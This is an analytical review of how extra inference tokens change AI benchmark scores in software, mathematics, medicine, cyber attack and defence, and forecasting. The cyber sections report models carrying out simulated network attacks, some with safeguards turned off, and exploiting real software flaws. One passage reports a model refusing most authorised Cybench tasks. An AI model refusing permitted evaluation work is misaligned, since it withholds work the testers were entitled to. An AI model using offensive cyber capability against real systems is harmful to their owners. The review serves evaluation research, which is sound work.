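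Scores on the two software benchmarks had little room to rise because the usual budgets were already large. The published limits for these benchmarks are in minutes or steps, so the researchers converted them to tokens and measured the gain from the highest limit. The largest budget tested was less than double that limit for SWE-Bench Pro and 37% above it for TerminalBench. By comparison, it was ten times the usual budget for FrontierMath and 78 times for Humanity's Last Exam.

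A fairer comparison is the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens, which the table's figures put at about 12 points for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. The TerminalBench figure is rough because it is extrapolated from a small increase, but all six models were still improving on that benchmark at 10 million tokens. Extra computation therefore seems to help almost as much on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath.

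AISI's blog post about this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports larger gains, about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The software figure is larger mainly because the post measures from 1 million tokens, so it includes gains that many ordinary evaluations already capture. The post's percentages are also probably relative increases, which would explain the 22% figure. Average accuracy on FrontierMath rose 11.7 points, from about 51% to 62.5%, which is a relative gain of 23%. The baseline can't explain the 22% figure, because 1 million tokens is already the usual budget for FrontierMath and far above the usual one for Humanity's Last Exam.

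HealthBench scores barely changed even though the largest budget was more than 600 times the usual one, but the models rarely used all of it. Every attempt without feedback, and 99.5% of those with feedback, ended because the model was repeating itself, which shows that the models soon ran out of different answers to submit. The researchers also limited each stretch of reasoning to 16,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how the models would have done with a single, much longer chain of thought.

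### How much of the gain is guessing

The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model never identified which one.

Feedback matters most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without. Each rejection rules out an answer. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 20, a model with no knowledge of the subject will find it 60% of the time within 12 different guesses. Leaving out multiple-choice questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

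The pattern of submissions also suggests some guessing. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 25.2 points between the first and last submissions with feedback, and by 9.3 points without it. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of these gains, compared with three on FrontierMath, and most submissions were short attempts at an answer. Some of the successes were surely real corrections, in which a model found its mistake after being told it was wrong, but the published figures don't separate these from lucky guesses.

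Even the 8.3 points probably overstate the benefit to a user, who usually needs one answer rather than a list that contains the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the condition without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, having another model try to pick the best submission from each attempt recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

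Grading errors explain little of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. In a check against two stronger models, GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers, accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 12% of the correct ones, so it was too strict.

### One long attempt or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared a single attempt with the whole budget to ten independent attempts with a tenth of it each. They counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task.

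| Benchmark | One long attempt (%) | Any of ten shorter attempts (%) | Total budget at which ten became better (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |

On the software and mathematics tasks, splitting the token budget across several attempts helped only when the total was very large. A model may need hundreds of thousands of tokens just to explore a software project, and each of ten attempts must repeat that exploration. An expert question requires little exploration, and starting over can help a model avoid a wrong answer that it would otherwise keep repeating.

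The advantage of ten attempts was generally smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt, even at the largest budget.

These figures hold only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A software developer can often do this by running tests, but a patient given ten different pieces of health advice usually can't tell which is right.

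Grading errors are another reason to doubt the HealthBench gain. For this comparison, the researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38 out of 1. GPT-4o-mini's scores were higher than the stronger graders' about as often as they were lower, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but that is true only of an average, not when the best of several scores counts. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of ten equally good answers would score about 0.37 too high. The errors tended to cluster on particular questions, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it could still account for some of the 28-point gain.

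*Think Deep, Think Fast*, a comparison of ways to spend inference compute on hard reasoning problems, found that simple voting, which takes the most common answer from separate attempts, worked best for reasoning models. It consistently beat having a model revise its answer step by step. Single long attempts did succeed on FrontierMath, but AISI's models could run programs between steps there, and the results gave them much more to go on than a model has when it only rereads its own answer.

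### Checking work or knowing enough

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

Several of the results fit this explanation. Scores on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where models could run programs, rose a lot with each tenfold increase in tokens. Telling models whether they were right added almost nothing to those gains, as one would expect if they could already check their own answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no way to test an answer, the same feedback nearly doubled the gain.

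Other results fit this explanation less well. Models could run code on SWE-Bench Pro too, yet they gained almost nothing beyond 16 million tokens. They may have already gotten most of the benefit by then, or they may have written tests that missed what the benchmark's own tests covered. On HealthBench, telling models their score after every submission raised the gain only from 0.1 to 0.5 points, though it should have helped more if a lack of feedback was the main problem. But a total score is weak feedback, because it doesn't show which part of an answer was wrong.

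An alternative explanation is that the tasks differ in how much outside knowledge they need. A FrontierMath problem states everything that determines its answer, although a model still needs to know useful techniques. A good reply about a patient's symptoms depends on medical facts that the conversation doesn't contain, and a model that doesn't know them can't work them out by writing another draft. A doctor in a clinic could order a test to get new information and feedback, but HealthBench doesn't allow that.

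The five benchmarks can't separate these explanations, because most of the tasks that let models check their answers with tools also supplied the information they needed. McFadyen and colleagues accept that missing knowledge might explain the flat HealthBench scores, but say the cause could also be the grader or the way they ran the models. Newer models scored hardly any higher than older ones on HealthBench, although they did better on every other benchmark, which is some evidence that the grader or the set-up was the cause.

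An experiment could separate the two by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could take a few hundred clinical questions with precise answers, such as the rate at which to run a drip, so that lucky guesses would be rare. They would run one model at several token budgets in four conditions:

- with no help
- with the relevant treatment guidelines
- with a checker that points out errors in calculation or logic but supplies no medical facts
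- with both the guidelines and the checker

Only the final answer would count toward the score. If missing knowledge is the bottleneck, extra tokens should start to help when the model gets the guidelines. If checking is the bottleneck, extra tokens should start to help when the model gets the checker. If the model needs both, the score should rise with the budget only when it gets both.

The experiment with GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus covered part of this design. Extra compute didn't help the model without search, but it did once search provided documents, even though the model still had no checker. This supports the knowledge explanation for obscure facts, although documents can also help a model check an answer it already has. It is weaker evidence about medicine, where a doctor who knows the relevant facts must still judge how they apply to a patient.

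### Rebuilding whole programs

Longer tasks need larger budgets even when nothing is missing. AISI looked at the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and compared this with how long a skilled person would take. The relationship was roughly

$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{b}, \qquad 0.7 \le b \le 1.0$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot. A fixed token budget will cut off the longest tasks first, and those failures will look like a lack of ability.

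*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, allows token budgets large enough for tasks that would take a person weeks. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can read the documentation, run the original program on any input and test its own version against example cases. The new program must match the original exactly on every test. Epoch AI keeps an average of 34% of the test cases hidden, so a model can't pass by storing a table of the right outputs.

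Many details of a program's behavior, such as the exact wording of an error message, are close to arbitrary, so a model can't work them out by reasoning alone. But it can discover them if it can run the program. MirrorCode therefore gives models a source for the missing facts and a way to check the result, both of which HealthBench may lack.

One of the programs is gotree, which has about 16,000 lines of code and provides a set of tools for biologists. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14 hours for $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they did not meet the benchmark's strict standard. One of the longest runs, an attempt at a larger program, took 19 days and cost $2,600. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many other software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task.

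In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, with 56%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes further results from the MirrorCode paper. Models had at least one perfect attempt on 17 of the 25 programs, and their best attempts at another four passed more than 99% of the tests. They struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library for verifying emails. Models had plenty of feedback on these programs and, in most cases, a billion tokens for each attempt. A model that can check its work may therefore still fail to finish a task, even with a very large token budget.

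Memorisation may have helped with some of the successes, because the original programs are open source and the models probably saw their code in pretraining. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to remember. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results.

MirrorCode shows that current models can keep making progress over very long runs, and McFadyen and colleagues cite its preliminary results as an example of strong inference scaling. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, but comparing different models doesn't measure the effect of extra tokens.

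### Models that use tokens better

AISI's blog post concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving.

The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is weaker on other tasks than in McFadyen and colleagues' cyber tests. They measured how fast each model's score rose with the token budget once it had begun to solve tasks, then calculated the rank correlation between this slope and the model's release date. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper slope than every older one, and a correlation of about 0 would mean there was no relationship. The correlation was 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, 0.07 for Humanity's Last Exam and −0.07 for HealthBench. If six models were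 in random order, a correlation of 0.60 or more would occur about 7% of the time. The pattern is therefore plausible for mathematics and command-line tasks, but academic and medical questions show no sign of it.

Newer models also solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

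Using more tokens may not be enough for an older or simpler model to close these gaps. In *Think Deep, Think Fast*, general-purpose models given ten times as much inference compute were still less accurate than models whose training had focused on reasoning. The paper calls this limit the "Reasoning Floor".

The general models probably lacked a method rather than a fact. To use a long chain of thought well, a model has to detect when an approach is failing, go back and try another. If it hasn't learned to do this, extra tokens may only produce more versions of the same mistake, and a vote among them will select that mistake.

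A tenfold increase is small compared with the budgets in AISI's tests, so a general model might still catch up on some problems if it had thousands of attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. If it couldn't reliably recognise correct answers, more attempts would also give it more wrong answers to choose from.

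## Tests of cyber attack and defence

An attacker usually starts with few facts about a target, but can learn more by probing it and often see at once whether an attempt has worked. Attack tasks therefore provide the information and feedback that AISI's medical test may have lacked, so extra computation should help with them. AISI's results show that it does, especially for recent models. The evidence on defence is weaker and more mixed.

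### Puzzles and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. McFadyen and colleagues analysed results from 71 of AISI's puzzles, which test skills such as cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, attempted each puzzle five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

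AISI's other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that puzzles test skills in isolation, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across several machines. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Five models attempted it with up to 100 million tokens.

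In both tests, the model found out when it had completed the task but got no feedback on partial progress. A flag is usually too long to guess, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains from larger budgets, though they may explain some of the gains on Humanity's Last Exam.

### What larger budgets add

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget $B$:

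$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} B$$

Every doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, but each doubling takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. By the formula, it would gain about 18 points from each tenfold increase, or about 5 from each doubling.

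About 8% of the puzzles were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even with the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success on difficult tasks by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. As the budget grew, the cost per success fell at first because more attempts succeeded, then rose because the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong.

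The Last Ones needed more tokens than most puzzles. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million.

The smooth average hides sharper changes on individual tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that, on a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between attempts. Each task therefore has its own S-shaped curve, with success unlikely below a certain token budget and much more likely above it. Averaging many tasks with different thresholds gives a smooth line. They also found that new models solve new tasks, and that it is hard to predict which ones.

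### How long a task models can complete

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, AISI timed experts on more than a third of its puzzles and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. The usual form is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta\log_2 t)}}$$

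where $t$ is the human time and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the curve passes through 0.8.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave models a budget of 2.5 million tokens per puzzle so that they could be compared. It found that the 80% horizon of leading models doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, an independent analysis using other task sets, found a doubling time of about five months.

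These time-horizon estimates depend heavily on the token budget. AISI later found that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the frontier time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so small budgets also make progress look slower.

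The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest puzzle takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. When a model succeeds at every length, the results barely constrain $\beta$, and many different horizons fit them about equally well. AISI had warned that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap because success rates were too high. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better evidence, because both figures lie within the range of puzzle lengths.

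Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest puzzles is also hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon at the same budget. The 2-hour figure may describe the trend across leading models rather than the best one, or the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for this model.

### How token needs grow with human time

AISI gives an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 for its power law relating human time to the fewest tokens needed to solve a task. But its examples imply that token needs rise much more steeply. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. From one minute to a 40-hour week, human time rises 2,400-fold and tokens rise about a million-fold, which requires an exponent of about 1.8. One possible explanation is that AISI fitted human time against tokens, in which case the exponent needs to be inverted.

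| Reading | Exponent for tokens against human time | Extra tokens for a task ten times as long |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated exponent, taken as tokens against time | 0.7–1.0 | 5–10 times |
| Stated exponent, taken as time against tokens | 1.0–1.4 | 10–27 times |
| AISI's examples | about 1.8 | about 60 times |

Inverting the exponent brings it closer to the examples, but they still don't fully match. The examples are only orders of magnitude, so they can't establish which exponent is correct.

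The Last Ones provides a rough check. Its minimum of 30 million tokens for 20 hours of expert work is 1.5 million per hour, which is consistent with an hour-long task needing a few million. If an hour-long task needed 1 million tokens and the exponent were 1.8, a 20-hour task would need about 200 million. This single exercise therefore supports a roughly proportional relationship, which is also how AISI describes it in words.

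However, reliable success may take more tokens than the most efficient successful run. At the frontier, 20 times as many tokens raised the 80% horizon only sevenfold, so the tokens needed grew roughly as the horizon to the power of 1.5. A forecaster who assumes that a task ten times as long needs five times as many tokens could therefore badly underestimate the number required.

A proportional relationship would also change what "inference scaling" means here. A person needs more hours for a longer job, but taking those hours doesn't make the person better at it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this argument about AI. As long as the model's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost, a larger budget pays for more work. Returns diminish only when the model's cost for each further gain rises relative to a person's.

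### When a newer model helps more than a larger budget

Older models gained less than newer ones from AISI's larger token budgets, but some kept improving. On the puzzles, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving at 50 million tokens, by at least 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

The difference was clearer on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, levelled off after completing only a small part of the attack. McFadyen and colleagues call this a "capability floor". GPT-4o, an even older model, stopped improving on AISI's ranges well before 10 million tokens. More of the same kind of computation would probably not have got either model to the end.

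Older models may have lacked skills more than facts. AISI says many earlier models struggled to keep track of their progress, recover from failures and plan over long periods. But the tests don't separate these skills from technical knowledge, and a newer model may have more of both.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a puzzle as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of its five attempts. Newer models had more puzzles within reach, solved them more consistently and used fewer output tokens on them. The gains in reach and consistency were largest on harder puzzles.

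Two versions of Mythos Preview suggest how much further training can add. The first version AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower, a harder range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference on either range, but the newer version also did better on other cyber tests.

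Some agents may have looked up knowledge they lacked. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that agents in one cyber evaluation had internet access, to match the tools of a real attacker. When agents can search, a score that rises with more tokens doesn't show whether they used those tokens for reasoning, testing or finding documents.

### Attack puzzles and incident investigations

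*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares how spending affects attack and defence. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag puzzles. The defence test had 31 questions about two simulated incidents at a fictional company, one of them a ransomware attack. The models had to search the company's security logs and could look up a limited amount of outside information.

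Most attempts had a spending limit of $2.10. To see how a smaller budget would have changed the results, the researchers counted completed attempts that had cost more than $0.80 as failures.

| Model | Attack, up to $0.80 (%) | Attack, full budget (%) | Defence, up to $0.80 (%) | Defence, full budget (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6 | 74.4 | 91.3 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1 | 86.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
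| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 94.0 | 74.1 | 81.0 |

Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on attack but only 2.6 on defence, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.3 on attack and none on defence. In a separate run, doubling DeepSeek's spending limit to $4.20 raised its defence score by only 0.9 points. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack puzzles benefit more from extra computation, while investigation depends more on choosing the right searches.

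GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points on attack and 6.9 on defence. A likely reason is that each model had more room to improve on one test than on the other. Opus 4.8 had already earned 91.3% of the defence points by $0.80, so it could gain at most 8.7 more. With the extra money, Opus 4.8 gained 42% of the points still available on attack and 30% on defence, while GPT-5.5 gained about 30% and 27%. On this measure, only DeepSeek shows a large difference between attack and defence.

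Even DeepSeek's result is weak evidence about what more spending can do, because the model used only about a tenth of the larger budget. When the limit doubled, its total cost fell from $43.50 to $39.29, or about 42 cents per attempt at a question. A separate limit on the number of messages also cut off 14 of its 93 attempts.

Some models may also have known the defence answers already, because the incidents and questions have been public since 2017. With no tools, logs or background on the case, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still earned 50–55% of the points. A bigger budget for searching logs can't raise scores much on questions that a model can answer from memory.

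#### Why attack may still benefit more

Extra computation should nonetheless help on attack puzzles. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) points out that a successful attack is usually easy to verify, because the attacker gains access or obtains hidden information. A model can therefore try many approaches and recognise the one that works.

A log search gives less feedback. It may return thousands of records even when the query is wrong, and a plausible but wrong account of an incident can fit many of them. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra spending on the defence test often went into more searches after the model had missed the crucial evidence.

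*SREGym* (2026) reports results consistent with this on a related task, in which agents had to diagnose and repair faults in running computer systems. An agent that filtered the system's data before the model read it used about 0.5 million tokens per run. Two general coding agents used 1.6 and 1.9 million without a matching rise in success. Because this compares different agents, it doesn't show how a larger token budget would affect any one of them.

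Defence also includes very different tasks. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents attacked and defended the same kinds of system. Claude Sonnet 4 detected 60.9% of the vulnerabilities and patched 54.3%, but gained initial access as an attacker in 28.3% of cases. The apparent advantage for defence disappeared when defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every attack.

Hunting for signs of an intruder seems harder. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a test by the security company Simbian in which none of 11 leading models passed. To pass, a model had to find more than half the evidence for every type of attacker behaviour tested. Simbian sells security software, so it has an interest in the result.

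Other defensive work gives clearer feedback. When AISI used models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, its staff found and fixed several real mistakes in two weeks. A suspected mistake in a system's settings is often easy to confirm by looking at those settings. A model's ability to check its work may therefore matter more than whether the work is attack or defence.

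Refusals can also lower scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench because it refused most of the tasks. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model scored 87.2% in a new run. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed too, but neither knowledge nor computation explains the original low score.

### Mythos Preview on real software

The organisations with access to Mythos Preview used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it.

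Models clearly got better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. In Anthropic's own tests on real software, Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into a working exploit, which earlier models rarely managed.

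The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model, so the organisations were probably searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code.

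Reports from individual projects differ. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, but said the model had not found any new classes of flaw. The model found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Since those tools had already searched the code, there may have been few flaws left to find.

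If spending explains most of the rise in reports, finding flaws was largely limited by computation, and older models could have found many more with larger budgets. A fair test would give old and new models the same code and the same budget. The jump in models' ability to exploit flaws is harder to attribute to spending, because the benchmarks compare models on the same tasks, though not always with the same budget.

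A model's search for flaws is also more useful if the model is good at exploiting them. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so people have fewer false alarms to investigate. Once a model can produce suspected flaws faster than people can check them, improving the checks helps more than searching further.

### How real networks differ from test ranges

The ranges in AISI's token-budget tests make attacks easier than they would be on a well-defended network. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond to it, and it is not penalised for setting off alerts. These conditions also make extra computation more useful, because the model can keep trying until something works.

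On a monitored network, each attempt may reveal the intruder. If defenders cut off access after a few suspicious actions, more thinking can improve the attacker's choice of each action but can't increase the number of attempts. Feedback is also less reliable, because an action may appear to succeed while defenders are watching and preparing to respond.

Real organisations also have many arbitrary details that a model can't learn in pretraining. A company's staff may know which old server still runs the payroll, which alerts are routine and who can approve a change. An attacker has to discover these facts, and searching for them gives defenders more chances to detect the attack. A human defender can ask a colleague, but an AI agent that sees only the logs may lack these facts too.

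Attackers can save computation by using information that others have left. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. RAND recommends that future tests include active defenders.

AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, solved it in every completed run. The models found routes that the designers had not intended, so success on earlier ranges can't have depended entirely on planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed in every attempt, so the advance seems to have come from better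 models rather than longer runs of an existing one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

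## Tests of forecasting world events

The answer to a forecasting question doesn't exist until the event happens, so a model can't have memorised it, find it online or check a guess against it beforehand. The model can only combine what it remembers about similar events, new evidence and its own judgement. Researchers can remove or improve one of these at a time, so forecasting is a useful way to compare their effects.

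### How to score a probability

Most forecasting studies use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score}=(p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gives a strike a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the strike happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

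Suppose the strike has a 70% chance given all the evidence available today. A forecast of 70% then has an expected score of 0.21, the best possible, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for one of 100%. Good reasoning can bring a model's expected score down to 0.21, but only new evidence, such as a leaked memo from the union, can lower it further.

### Three months of replayed news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 330 questions about events from January to March 2026, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister. The models' training data ended before these events. The simulation started on 24 December 2025, when the agents had about 7.1 million news articles. It then moved forward one day at a time, adding another 244,000 articles in total.

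An agent could name up to five possible answers to each question and give each a probability. Accuracy is the share of questions on which its top answer was right. The researchers also calculated a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, making no forecast scores 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seahawks won, a forecast of 55% for the Chiefs, 20% for the Bills, 15% for the Seahawks and 10% for the 49ers would have scored −0.075, slightly worse than no forecast.

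GPT-5.5 did best, with an accuracy of 24.8%. When no news arrived after the first day, its accuracy was 17.9%. It could still search the old articles and revise its forecasts, but the revisions mostly made it more confident without new evidence, and its skill score eventually fell below zero. The extra computation seems to have made its forecasts worse in that condition.

Goel and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 each question separately, one day before the event. Its accuracy was 31.2% with full use of the search tool, twice as high as when it was given only the results of a single search for the question's title. The same news was available in both cases, so the model gained by choosing its own searches and following up on what it found.

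The agent that received news daily could also search until the day before each event, yet it scored 6 points lower than the one that took each question separately. It had hundreds of questions to follow and may have kept old forecasts for too long. In another experiment, five models started from the weakest model's forecasts, and none raised the skill score even to zero. But asking each question separately did not clearly improve GPT-5.5's skill score, because the model distributed its probabilities poorly.

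More reasoning effort improved accuracy and skill score up to the "high" setting, but the "xhigh" setting didn't improve them further. With no reasoning, the skill score was far worse than expected from the accuracy, so reasoning seems to help a model decide how confident to be. High effort also led to many more searches, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of searching from the effect of reasoning.

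The accuracies are low partly because the researchers removed any question that a model could answer confidently from information available by June 2025.

### Forecasting without search

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price roughly shows the probability traders give the event. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) took 150 open questions from two such markets and recorded what four search services returned for them every two days. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the recorded search results to models released before the questions opened.

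Without any evidence, the four models had Brier scores between 0.258 and 0.300, all worse than always answering 50%. With search results from one service, they scored between 0.217 and 0.244, but the improvement was statistically clear for only two of them. The market price scored 0.176. Background knowledge alone therefore helped little on these questions, which the researchers had chosen because the market price left the outcome uncertain.

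The benefit of search also depends on how a system searches. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Without search, the system scored 0.123 (lower is better). Three pre-planned queries to the weaker of two search services improved the score only to 0.122, while letting the model direct its own searches on the better service improved it to 0.114. Poor search may explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from it.

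#### When search results reveal the outcome

These tests on past events have a serious weakness, because search engines may return pages written or updated after the forecast date. Goel and colleagues found that Brave's search engine returned a page dated 9 January 2026 that named the medallists in an Olympic ski race held that February.

Tao and colleagues measured the problem by repeating their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with filters to exclude later pages. One service's results still nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results, compared with 0.224 with results recorded before the event. A careless test on past events can therefore greatly exaggerate the value of search. Alur and colleagues checked their search results for leaks and estimated that about 1.65% revealed later information. FutureSim and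 ForecastGym largely avoid the problem by using stored copies.

### Search, notes and thinking time

In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) changed one part of a forecasting system at a time. The system takes up to ten steps on each question, and at every step it rewrites a structured note with its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and any open questions.

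The test used 400 ForecastBench questions. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The others, called dataset questions, asked whether a figure such as a share price would rise above its current value. Murphy converts the average Brier score $\bar B$ into an index:

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\,(1-\sqrt{\bar B})$$

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. The full system, without access to market prices, scored 69.4.

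| Change to the system | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No web search | −8.4 | −0.7 | −4.6 |
| All searches planned in advance | +1.7 | −9.2 | −3.8 |
| No structured notes | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.8 | −0.8 | −2.3 |
| Medium thinking budget | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Market price supplied | +7.1 | +0.2 | +3.7 |

The changes smaller than 2 points could be due to chance. Web search mattered mainly for market questions, probably because the system had other tools for fetching the figures needed for dataset questions.

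Removing the notes hurt the system's forecasts almost two-thirds as much as removing web search did. The notes contain no outside information, so they must have helped the system use the evidence it already had. Notes can also save computation. In ForecastGym, Gemini 3.8 Flash used half as many input tokens when it worked from its own notes and the latest results as when it reread all the evidence, and it forecast about as well.

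A test by the forecasting platform Metaculus suggests that extra reasoning helps more than Murphy's result for thinking time implies. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the platform's early 2026 tournament for AI forecasting systems. Metaculus entered eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, with the same prompt. The higher setting did better in all eight pairs. If the settings were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the comparisons weren't fully independent because all the pairs answered the same questions.

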